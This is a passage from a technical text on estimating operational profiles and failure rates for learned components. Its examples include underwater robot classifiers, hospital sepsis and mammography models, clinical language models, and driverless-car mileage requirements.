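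Crash records contain many more crashes than naturalistic driving data, but assessors cannot simply pool the two sources. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) calculates rates from both and warns that they "estimate different things". Its rate from crash records counts vehicles, so a collision between two vehicles of the selected type counts twice, while its rate from naturalistic driving counts crashes. The two rates also use mileages calculated in different ways. Even within crash data, the rate for a given scenario can differ by two to three orders of magnitude between fatal and non-fatal crashes.

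Underwater robots have no comparable fleet, so the assessor may have to rely on earlier missions by similar vehicles. Dong and colleagues suggest scaling such data with the help of domain experts. Mission records are biased if operators cancel missions in bad weather, because the records then lack conditions that a new robot sent out in all weathers will meet. Experts can supply figures for unlogged conditions, but these are opinions. If the assessor enters them as a stated number of imaginary missions, as in the example above, real data can outweigh them later.

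A simulator can produce any condition on request, but its programmers choose how often each condition occurs. Dong and colleagues collected their underwater images in a simulated tank containing six objects, with random noise to make each mission different. A profile fitted to these images demonstrates the method, but it describes only the simulated tank and does not show how often a real robot would encounter murky water.

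### Estimating a density from data points

Tables of conditions treat every demand in a group as equivalent. For quantities that vary continuously, such as speed or distance, the assessor can estimate a probability density instead. *Constrained Sampling from a Kernel Density Estimator to Generate Scenarios* (2021) proposes kernel density estimation for the parameters of road scenarios, because nobody knows the shape of their distribution in advance.

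The method places a small bump, called a kernel, over every observed data point and averages the bumps. For n observations X₁ to Xₙ of a single quantity, the estimated density at x is

Ôp(x) = (1 / nh) Σ K((x − Xⱼ) / h), summed over j = 1 to n

K is the shape of the bump, often the bell curve of the normal distribution, and h is its width, called the bandwidth. For d quantities that share one bandwidth, the h in front of the sum becomes hᵈ.

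Suppose the robot first sights an asset at 2, 3, 3.5 and 7 metres on four approaches. With a normal kernel and a bandwidth of 1 metre, the estimated density is 0.25 per metre at 3 metres and 0.06 at 5 metres, where no sighting took place. With a bandwidth of 0.3 metres, the density at 5 metres is practically zero. The bandwidth therefore determines how much probability goes to situations between those in the data.

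Analysts usually choose the bandwidth by cross-validation. They set aside some of the data, fit the density to the rest with various bandwidths, and keep the bandwidth that gives the highest density to the points they set aside. Dong and colleagues got 0.2 this way for their two-dimensional test problem, where both coordinates run from 0 to 1. They calculate the probability of each small cell by multiplying the density at its centre by its area, 0.000016.

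The estimate also has a variance, which is approximately

Var[Ôp(x)] ≈ Op(x) ∫ K²(u) du / (nh)

A narrow bandwidth increases the variance, while a wide one smooths out real differences. The formula also implies that the relative error grows as the density falls. With 1,000 observations, a normal kernel and a bandwidth of 1, the standard error is about 5% of the estimate where the density is 0.1, and about 53% where it is 0.001. The profile is therefore least reliable for rare demands, where a learned component may also perform worst.

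### Compressing images before estimating their density

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the size used for the underwater robot, consists of 196,608 numbers. Kernel density estimation fails with so many dimensions because hardly any image has neighbours. If 10,000 data points are spread evenly and a kernel covers half the range of every dimension, the kernel contains about 2,500 points in two dimensions and about 39 in eight. In 196,608 dimensions, the expected number is less than 10^-59,000. Real images are not spread evenly, but the bandwidth still has no useful setting, because a narrow kernel contains only the image at its centre and a kernel wide enough to reach other images blurs all of them together.

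Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image before estimating the density. They train a variational autoencoder, in which one neural network, the encoder, turns an image into a short list of numbers and another, the decoder, approximately rebuilds the image from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images and keeps the lists close to a simple distribution, so that similar lists produce similar images. For the underwater robot, each list has eight numbers. They fit the kernel density to these lists and then map the result back to regions of the original image space, where it is used to weight robustness results.

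Eight dimensions are manageable, but the estimate is still coarse because the kernel in the example had to cover half of every range to include 39 of 10,000 points. Compression can also discard information that affects failure. In the rebuilt underwater images, the objects keep their essential features but the background is blurred. If haze in the background causes the classifier to fail, two images with very different failure probabilities could have nearly the same eight numbers. An assessor can test for this by trying to predict the water's clarity from those eight numbers. If clarity can't be predicted, the profile needs it as a separate variable.

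Another way to estimate a complicated density is a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns to transform a simple distribution into the data's distribution. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (2025) compares the two methods for automated driving.

### Balanced datasets and near-identical frames

A density estimate describes the data used to fit it. Dong and colleagues assume in their examples that the dataset represents real use, but a balanced training set usually does not. An assessor can recognise a balanced dataset by its nearly equal category shares, or by comparing those shares with the shares in a sample of recordings from operation.

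The remedy is to give each data point a weight equal to its condition's share in use divided by its share in the dataset. If half of 1,000 images show murky water but only a tenth of real approaches do, each murky image gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each clear one 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The density formula then multiplies each kernel by its data point's weight. Reweighting reduces precision somewhat. A standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives about 610, so for estimating an average, the 1,000 weighted images give about the same precision as 610 images drawn from real use.

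Dong and colleagues note that a dataset for estimating the profile needs no manual labels, because the profile concerns only the inputs. This makes it much cheaper to collect than test data. But reweighting cannot create images of conditions that the dataset lacks, and it corrects only the variables the assessor has chosen. If all the murky images come from one harbour, they still represent only that harbour after reweighting.

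Successive frames from one camera cause a different error. Salako and Muhammad's illustrative log includes six consecutive monitor decisions during which the distance to an object shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres. At the recorded closing speed, the decisions are about a tenth of a second apart, so they are six records of almost the same situation.

Such repetition makes the profile look far more precise than it is. Suppose the robot records 1,000 frames on each of 100 missions, and the water is either clear or murky for a whole mission. If a tenth of the frames are murky, treating all 100,000 as independent gives a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. But only 100 observations of the water are independent, so the standard error is actually 3 percentage points.

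Near-copies also distort the choice of bandwidth. If analysts set frames aside at random, almost every one has a near-copy among the frames they keep, so cross-validation selects a very narrow kernel. The estimated density then has sharp peaks at the recorded scenes and is close to zero between them. To avoid this, analysts can keep one record per demand, set aside whole missions for cross-validation, and calculate uncertainty by resampling missions instead of frames.

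### Conditions missing from the logs

Rare conditions may be missing from the logs by chance. A condition that affects one mission in 500 has about a 67% chance of not appearing in 200 independent missions. If the logs of those 200 missions contain no example, the assessor can say with 95% confidence only that the condition affects less than about 1.5% of missions. If the component always failed in that condition, the condition could add up to about 1.5 percentage points to the failure rate.

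Herd and colleagues show how an overall figure can hide such a weakness. They tested an object detector on images from the BDD100K driving dataset, which are tagged by weather and time of day. It found 65% of the 24,650 people in the images, and also 65% of those in clear daylight. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 out of 22. Some of the 22 may have been in the same image, which would leave even fewer independent observations. The images contained only one truck in fog at night, which the detector missed.

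When the frequencies are so uncertain, an assessor can calculate a bound on the failure probability that holds for a range of profiles. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, developed such a bound for nuclear protection systems, which must respond to several kinds of plant fault. Their method applies when all the tests have succeeded. If the testers ran nᵢ tests on demands of class i, and this class makes up a share pᵢ of real use, then with confidence 1 − α the failure probability is at most

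q = max(pᵢ / nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

The maximum comes from the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use. The formula assumes at least ln(1/α) tests in that class, which is about 3 for 95% confidence. With fewer tests, the bound still holds but is looser than necessary.

In one example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread across five classes of demand. If the tests match real use, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure per demand is 0.001. The rarest class makes up 0.2% of the tests, or six tests. Suppose its share of real use could be ten percentage points higher, at 10.2%. With only six successes, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability within this class is 39%. Multiplying 39% by 10.2% gives a bound of 0.040, forty times the original. The simpler formula gives 0.051.

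To protect the claim, Bishop and Povyakalo add tests to the classes whose frequency is uncertain. The number needed for each class is the total number of tests multiplied by the possible increase in that class's share, here 3,000 × 0.1 = 300. Adding 300 successful tests to the rarest class alone lowers the bound only to about 0.0023, because another thinly tested class then becomes the worst case. Adding 300 to each of the five classes, or 1,500 in all, restores the bound of 0.001 even if any class's share is ten percentage points higher than expected.

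This works well for a listed condition of unknown frequency, such as fog at dawn, but it does not cover conditions that nobody listed. It also assumes that the mix of demands within each class stays the same, so testing in fog supports the claim only if the fog in the tests resembles the fog in use. Many learned components would fail at least once in thousands of tests, so assessors would need a version of the bound that allows for observed failures.

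### When the robot's behaviour changes its demands

A robot's decisions partly determine the situations it encounters next, just as an intervention by Salako and Muhammad's monitor changes what happens afterwards. A robot's operational profile therefore describes its environment and behaviour together.

The underwater robot's rule is to keep its maximum safe distance when the classifier is uncertain. Suppose the classifier mislabels 1% of assets seen from close up and 4% of those seen from far away, and each label is one demand. After a close-up demand, the robot retreats with probability 5%. After a distant one, it comes close again with probability 20%. In the long run, 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20% of demands are distant, and the classifier mislabels 1.6% of assets. If engineers make the rule more cautious, so that the robot retreats with probability 15%, the share of distant demands rises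 to 43% and the error rate to 2.3%, although neither the classifier nor the sea has changed. The robot may still be safer overall because it spends more time at a distance, but the old profile no longer gives the right error rate for its classifier.

The same effect limits what developers can learn in shadow mode, where a component processes live data without influencing the vehicle. The demands on the component then depend on the decisions of whoever is driving. Once the component takes control, it may follow other cars more closely or brake more often, and so meet different situations. Developers can detect this by comparing the profile from shadow mode with one from a small, supervised deployment where the component is in control.

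After deployment, the assessor can keep updating the profile from the demands the system encounters. Pietrantuono and colleagues developed a method for this, using web services as their example. They divide requests into classes and, as requests arrive, update a Dirichlet distribution for the shares of the classes and a separate distribution for the failure probability in each class. In an invented example with 4,000 requests and five failures, the same failure data give an expected failure probability of 0.0026 under one profile and 0.0052 under another.

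They tested the method on five language-processing services. For each service, they ran 500 tests spread evenly over the classes, then simulated operation under a different profile. Estimates from the tests alone differed from the true failure probability by 0.0243 on average. Updating them with data from 2,500 requests in operation reduced the average error to 0.0051. Only part of this improvement came from the new profile, because the updates also included new failure data.

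If the profile changes again, old observations become misleading. Pietrantuono and colleagues therefore run several versions of the Dirichlet model, each with a different length of history, and choose the one that best predicts the latest batch of requests. In a second experiment, the profile changed partway through operation. The average error was 0.0477 with the original tests alone, 0.0285 with the model's whole history, and 0.0049 with the history length selected this way. After a larger change, the errors were 0.0843, 0.0540 and 0.0185. Each figure comes from a single run per service, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

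Dong and colleagues propose a similar approach for learned components, combining a kernel density estimate that updates as data arrive with a detector for sudden changes. This way of estimating the profile transfers easily to robots because it needs only the inputs. Updating the failure probabilities is harder because a robot that mislabels a pipeline usually gives no sign of the error, whereas a web service often returns an error code when it fails.

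Changes in how often a rare condition occurs are also slow to detect. Suppose murky water normally affects 1% of missions, and the operator raises an alarm if it affects at least six of 200 missions. The chance of a false alarm would be less than 2%. But if the rate tripled to 3%, the operator would still have a 44% chance of missing the change in the next 200 missions.

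## Building the operational profile of clinical software

Unlike operators of underwater robots, hospitals already keep records of nearly every demand their software will receive. A breast screening service stores each woman's mammogram with the make of the machine, the radiologists' opinions and any later diagnosis of cancer. But these records depend on how staff work as well as on how ill the patients are, so the same program can receive different demands at two hospitals with similar patients.

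### What a clinical profile contains

The assessor can start with how often the disease occurs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at four US health systems. The model, from the hospital-records software company Epic Systems, estimates every 15 minutes how likely each patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis occurred in 2.2% of hospital visits at one health system and 7.1% at another.

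The operational profile of a program that looks for several findings needs a frequency for each. In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, 14.3% of 784 emergency patients had a lung opacity, but only three (0.38%) had a collapsed lung. A profile limited to the findings the software looked for would leave out others that were more common than either, at 16% to 21%.

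Equipment affects the inputs directly. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography program on images from the UK's National Health Service. The program would have recalled for further examination 10.9% of women imaged on one manufacturer's newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its older one.

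Local protocols determine what data the software has when it must act. The Epic model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases began in that hour without a blood count, compared with 9.8% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded these cases and set the alert threshold to catch 60% of the rest. If they had counted the excluded cases as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

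Hospitals also record the same facts differently. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a less detailed diagnosis code, a laboratory result in different units and a slightly different database query. Each changes the model's input even though the patient's condition is the same.

The operational profile also depends on how patients reach the software. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied the same Epic model in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Sepsis affected 10.2% of directly admitted patients, but only 0.3% of those sent home from the emergency department. In breast screening, Google's program recalled more women overall than the first human reader (6.5% against 5.5%), but fewer of those attending for the first time (7.1% against 11.8%). How the program compares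 with a human reader would therefore depend on a service's share of first-time attenders.

Finally, the profile has to describe how staff use the output. They may see every alert, or the hospital may silence repeat alerts for eight hours. In the Swedish mammography trial, the software determined how many radiologists read each image. Staff reactions can also change the records that assessors later use as ground truth. In the Epic study, a case counts as sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that an alert may prompt these orders, which could turn a false alarm into a recorded case. They found no significant change in the recorded frequency of sepsis after the new model went into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

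### Test sets with too much disease

Researchers often enrich a test set with diseased patients because a random sample would contain too few to measure what share of them the software detects. Suppose a program detects 80% of diseased patients (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones (its specificity). The table compares an enriched test set with a population in which 0.6% of patients have the disease.

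| Per 10,000 patients | Half have the disease | 0.6% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients found | 4,000 | 48 |
| Diseased patients missed | 1,000 | 12 |
| False alarms | 250 | 497 |
| Error rate | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Positive results that are right | 94% | 9% |

The error rate is lower in real use, yet more than nine out of ten positive results are wrong. The error rate alone is a poor guide for rare diseases, because a program that labelled everyone healthy would be wrong only 0.6% of the time but would miss every case. Misses and false alarms therefore need separate rates here too.

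*External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* used such an enriched set to test a program that looks for a narrowed heart valve in an electrocardiogram. Of the 5,425 Korean patients in the test, 1,095 (about 20%) had moderate to severe narrowing. The program had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 65%, and 37% of its positive results were correct. In *Comprehensive clinical application analysis of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms*, the condition affected 0.6% of patients in one validation set and 0.9% in the other. At those frequencies, the same sensitivity and specificity would make only 1.4% to 2.1% of positive results correct. The Korean patients were all at least 60 years old, and the condition probably affects more than 0.9% of such patients, but still far fewer than 20%.

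### Why the frequency of disease is not enough

The calculations above use the test set's sensitivity and specificity for the clinic. This is valid only if diseased patients are as hard to detect in the clinic as in the test set, and healthy patients are as easy to rule out.

Suppose that the program with 80% sensitivity finds 95% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones, and that two thirds of the diseased patients in the test set were severe. If only a fifth of cases in the clinic are severe, its sensitivity there is

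0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59%

Out of 10,000 patients, the program would miss about 25 of the 60 who have the disease, twice as many as predicted from the table. Reweighting the test results to a disease frequency of 0.6% does not reveal this, because it gives every diseased patient the same weight. The assessor needs separate failure rates for mild and severe cases, and the share of each in real use.

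Google's mammography program shows how large this effect can be. Kelly and colleagues counted 2,001 cancers, of which radiologists had found 876 at screening. Another 336 were found before the next screening round and 789 during it. The program detected 91.3% of the cancers found at screening but only about 25% of the rest, so its sensitivity for all cancers was 54.1%. The 91.3% figure excludes cancers that radiologists had missed, which are often harder to see, while the 54.1% figure includes some that may not have been visible yet. An assessor comparing two products needs to check that their sensitivities were measured on the same groups of cancers.

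Detection rates also depend on lesion size. In *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Commercial Software for Detecting Ischemic Lesions on DWI*, a program for brain scans detected at least one lesion in 95% of stroke patients, but only 84% of all lesions. The lesions it missed were smaller than those it detected. A hospital that sees more patients with a single tiny lesion should expect the program to detect a lesion in fewer than 95% of its stroke patients.

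Specificity also varies, because other illnesses can resemble the disease. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. In about a third of them, sensitivity or specificity changed with disease prevalence. Specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage-point increase in prevalence. This may be because clinics with many diseased patients also see more people with related conditions.

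*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that vendors' test sets may contain more obvious disease than routine screening does. To check for this, a buyer can ask the vendor for the number of test cases and the failure rate at each level of severity. The buyer can then adjust the sensitivity estimate to the mix of severity expected in routine screening, which a single sensitivity figure does not allow.

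### Records, archives and silent running

Routine records are the easiest source to use for the profile. In *Duodenal Biopsy Audit*, a team developing software to examine samples of the small intestine counted how often each diagnosis occurred at a large UK hospital. They estimate that a tool recognising only normal tissue and coeliac disease could reduce a pathologist's workload by up to 80%. But records contain doctors' diagnoses, which may differ from the diseases patients had. For instance, the sepsis definition used in the Epic study leaves out anyone who never received cultures and antibiotics.

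With archived images, researchers can use later diagnoses to check earlier readings. Kelly and colleagues selected 125,000 women from five screening services, most of whom attended in 2016, and used 39 months of follow-up to find cancers that the radiologists had missed. Local databases lacked some of these cancers, so the researchers added known cases until each service matched its reported rate. They also required follow-up for women without cancer, and acknowledge that this may have excluded women who could not attend regularly. Long follow-up also means that the images are old, and only 4,692 came from the newer machine, compared with 77,840 from the older model.

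In silent running, the hospital version of shadow mode, staff do not see the software's answers. Kelly and colleagues ran a program this way at 12 sites in London for about two months from late 2023, with thresholds based on the archive. In the first two weeks, the program would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the thresholds, the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The old thresholds no longer suited the new images, which the researchers could not have learned from the archive alone.

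Silent running provides current inputs, but patients' outcomes may not be known for years. Only 73 of the 9,266 women in London had a cancer found at that screening. Even if the program detected 90% of these cancers, the 95% margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. Sepsis develops within hours or days, so Dutta and colleagues could compare silent predictions with outcomes for 198,494 hospital visits in less than six months. Neither study measured how staff would respond to the output. Some hospitals, including those in the Epic study, could not run a silent test because they already relied on sepsis alerts and could not switch them off.

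### Three kinds of shift

An assessor who applies results from one hospital to another needs to know what has changed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines three kinds of distribution shift by which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes, where X is the inputs, such as an image or a set of laboratory values, and Y is the disease status.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of disease for a given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Google's program on the newer mammography machine is a likely example, though a new machine might also change the probability of cancer for a given image pattern. The images were different, and the program recalled more women.

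*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) provides software that measures such differences between hospitals with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If one service takes 10% of its images on the newer machine and another takes 60%, the distance between their machine profiles is about 0.46. The distance measures how much the inputs differ, but it does not predict whether the program will fail more often.

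In label shift, the disease frequency P(Y) changes, while diseased patients still look like diseased patients elsewhere, and healthy ones like healthy ones. That is, P(X | Y) stays the same. An assessor can then correct a predicted risk with Bayes' rule. If the frequency changes from π₁ to π₂, then

new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained where 10% of patients have sepsis and used where 20% do. Correcting for this difference multiplies the predicted odds of sepsis by 2.25, so a predicted risk of 30% becomes about 49%.

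Guan and colleagues review a study of seven models for acute kidney injury that documents such a change. Over nine years the models continued to rank patients well by risk, but their predicted risks moved away from the actual ones. The causes were a change in how often the injury occurred and a change in how the patients' data related to it. The formula above cannot correct for the second change.

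That second cause is concept shift, in which P(Y | X) changes, so that the same input no longer implies the same probability of disease. New guidelines can cause it overnight by changing who counts as ill. Dutta and colleagues effectively isolated this effect by testing the same model on the same patients under three official definitions of sepsis. They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under the first definition, sepsis affected 2.9% of hospital visits and the AUROC was 0.89. The figures were 2.0% and 0.85 under the second definition, and 1.2% and 0.94 under the third.

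Real events usually combine several shifts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients triggering a sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed many healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14%. The number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The study did not measure how many alerts were correct.

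### When software moves to another hospital

External validation tests a model on patients who were not in its developer's data. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals were already using, on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays but still missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), and only about 12% of its alerts were correct.

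The definition of sepsis was also part of the explanation. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh points out that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded scores from after the clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since it used a different definition. But a warning is of little use once treatment has begun, so the Michigan figure is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy the model.

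Later studies confirmed the result elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Real differences rather than chance accounted for 99.7% of the variation between the results, so the average is a poor prediction of the AUROC at any one hospital.

Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a similar failure in maternity care. Kovacheva and colleagues took a model for severe bleeding after birth that had previously performed well and tested it on 87,662 deliveries from outside its development data. Its AUROC dropped to 0.60, and refitting the model to local data raised the AUROC to 0.75. But performance does not always fall. The Mayo Clinic's electrocardiogram program, developed in the United States, reached an AUROC of 0.85 in Korea without local adjustment.

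Hospitals can fine-tune the second version of Epic's sepsis model on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits after this version was introduced. At each health system, they chose a threshold that would catch 60% of the included sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis frequency | AUROC | Alert threshold | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
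| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But results from one site still do not transfer to another. If MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had used Michigan's sensitivity and specificity with its own sepsis frequency, it would have expected about 6% of alerts to be correct, but 20% were. One likely reason is that sepsis more often began in the emergency department at MetroHealth and Emory, and infections that patients arrive with seem easier to predict than those they acquire in hospital. Because of the fine-tuning, the four sites were also not running exactly the same model.

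The choice of demand matters here as much as it did for camera frames. The figures above count each hospital visit once. If each score counts as a demand, and an alert is correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, 2% to 4% of alerts are correct. Counting scores also gives more weight to patients who stay longer. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth.

In line with these results, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 for version 2 after local training. The AUROC hardly changed when they used only scores from before doctors had ordered cultures or antibiotics. But it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. This suggests that part of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis depends on clinicians already suspecting it.

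### Profiles for clinical language models

A doctor might ask a language model for a drug dose, mention that the patient has kidney disease, and then request a note to the pharmacist. A misunderstanding in the first answer can carry over into the next, so these messages are not independent demands. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, from November 2025, therefore treats a whole task as one demand. A task is a series of related prompts with a single goal, given in a new session that has no memory of earlier sessions. This excludes assistants that remember previous conversations, and agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools.

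To draw up a profile, the assessor needs to know what users ask. The paper mentions two sources of such data, OpenAI's report on the use of ChatGPT and Clio, a system that gathers statistics on people's tasks while protecting their privacy. Both cover general use, so a hospital would have to sample its own sessions, divide them into tasks and count each type. Logs from an earlier model can underrepresent the questions it answered badly, because clinicians may have stopped asking them.

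The method arranges the types of task in two levels, with broad domains divided into subdomains. If θᵢⱼ is the probability of success in subdomain j of domain i, the overall probability of success is

p = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ

Here Wᵢ is the domain's share of all tasks, and Ωᵢⱼ is the subdomain's share of its domain. Suppose an assistant succeeds in 98% of paperwork tasks, 94% of questions about doses and 80% of questions about diagnosis. On a ward where 70% of tasks are paperwork and four fifths of the clinical questions concern doses, it fails in about 4% of tasks. In an emergency department where 20% of tasks are paperwork and half of the clinical questions concern diagnosis, it fails in about 11%.

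Some subdomains will have few test results. The method assumes that success rates within a domain cluster around a common mean μ, with a strength ν that works like a number of imaginary past tasks. After C successes in N tests, the expected success rate for given values of μ and ν is

(νμ + C) / (ν + N)

The model estimates μ and ν from all the subdomains, so the estimate for a subdomain with few tests also uses evidence from the others. The assessor also has to supply prior beliefs about μ and ν. If these are given as ranges instead of exact values, the result is also a range.

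In a simplified example with ν fixed at 10, an assessor believes that μ lies between 0.80 and 0.95. If the assistant answers 19 of 20 questions about children's doses correctly, its expected success rate lies between 90% and 95%. If it answers 190 of 200 correctly, the range narrows to between 94.3% and 95%. The width of the range shows how much the conclusion still depends on the assessor's prior beliefs.

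The method treats the domains as independent, so failures in one do not affect the estimate for another. The paper justifies this with the example of law and coding, which require different skills. The assumption is harder to defend within a hospital, where a model that confuses milligrams with micrograms could make the same mistake in a discharge letter and in an answer about doses. The method also assumes that each response was correctly scored as a success or failure. Specialists may disagree about whether clinical advice was acceptable, but the method does not widen its calculated range to reflect that uncertainty.

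## Estimating the failure rate from samples of real operation

An assessor who has an operational profile can estimate the failure probability by operational testing. The number of demands required depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be.

### How many demands are enough

Suppose the failure probability has to be below p. The tester chooses n so that a system with a failure probability of exactly p would have only a 5% chance of getting through n independent demands without a failure:

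(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this gives about 3,000 demands. For any small p, the number is close to 3/p, so a target ten times stricter takes ten times as many demands. After 3,000 demands without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a thousand. The 95% means that a system with a failure probability of one in a thousand or higher would complete 3,000 demands without a failure at most 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

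If the tester sees k failures, n has to satisfy

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i = 0 to k

The number of demands required rises from about 3,000 with no failures to about 4,740 with one, 6,290 with two and 17,000 with ten. The tester should decide in advance how many failures to allow. Someone who plans 3,000 demands, sees one failure and then continues to 4,740 gives the system two chances to pass, so a system with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

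A system that meets the target can still fail this test. A system with a failure probability of 0.0005, half the permitted maximum, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 demands without a failure. At 0.0001, the chance is 74%. Developers therefore need either a system several times better than the target or a longer test that allows some failures. Justified prior beliefs about the system can reduce the number of demands needed.

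### Frames, patients and the effective sample size

The formula assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test and that the test demands are independent and follow the profile of real use. If engineers update the software halfway through, each version has been tested on only half the demands. If the mix of demands in real use changes after the test, the result applies only to the earlier mix.

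Assessors often break the independence assumption by counting camera frames, or several scans of the same patient. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent demands such data are worth:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of demands in each group, such as the frames from one approach. The correlation ρ is 0 if failures within a group are independent, and 1 if the demands in a group always succeed or fail together.

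Suppose the underwater robot's classifier labels 3,000 frames correctly, 30 from each of 100 approaches. If the correlation ρ between frames from the same approach is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 194 independent frames, and the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 1.5%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 were independent. If ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 100 independent frames, and the bound is about 3%. Repeat patients usually reduce the effective sample size less because each contributes only a few scans. For 3,000 scans from 1,500 patients, with ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size is about 2,300.

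Estimating ρ requires comparing failures, so an assessor cannot do it from a record that has none. Unless the assessor has a good estimate from elsewhere, the safe choice is to count each approach or patient once.

### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Treating each mile as a demand, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than this. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

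They also considered two harder tasks. The first is estimating the failure rate to a given precision. An estimate based on x events has a relative margin of error of about 1.96/√x, so accuracy to within 20% takes 96 events. The second, showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, takes even longer. The table gives the miles needed at 95% confidence.

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
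|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, if no events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of proving a true 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone. They added that the death rate for human drivers is uncertain and changes over time; in 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

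### What driverless fleets have since shown

Fleets have now driven such distances, but mostly in passenger service after release. By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that the US road safety regulator requires. For comparison, it uses police crash records and mileage for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Several adjustments make the two sets of figures comparable:

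- It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because a crash often involves more than one. A fleet's own rate counts its vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison.
- It weights human crash rates by where its cars drive, because rates are higher in dense districts.
- It raises the human injury figure, because the regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.

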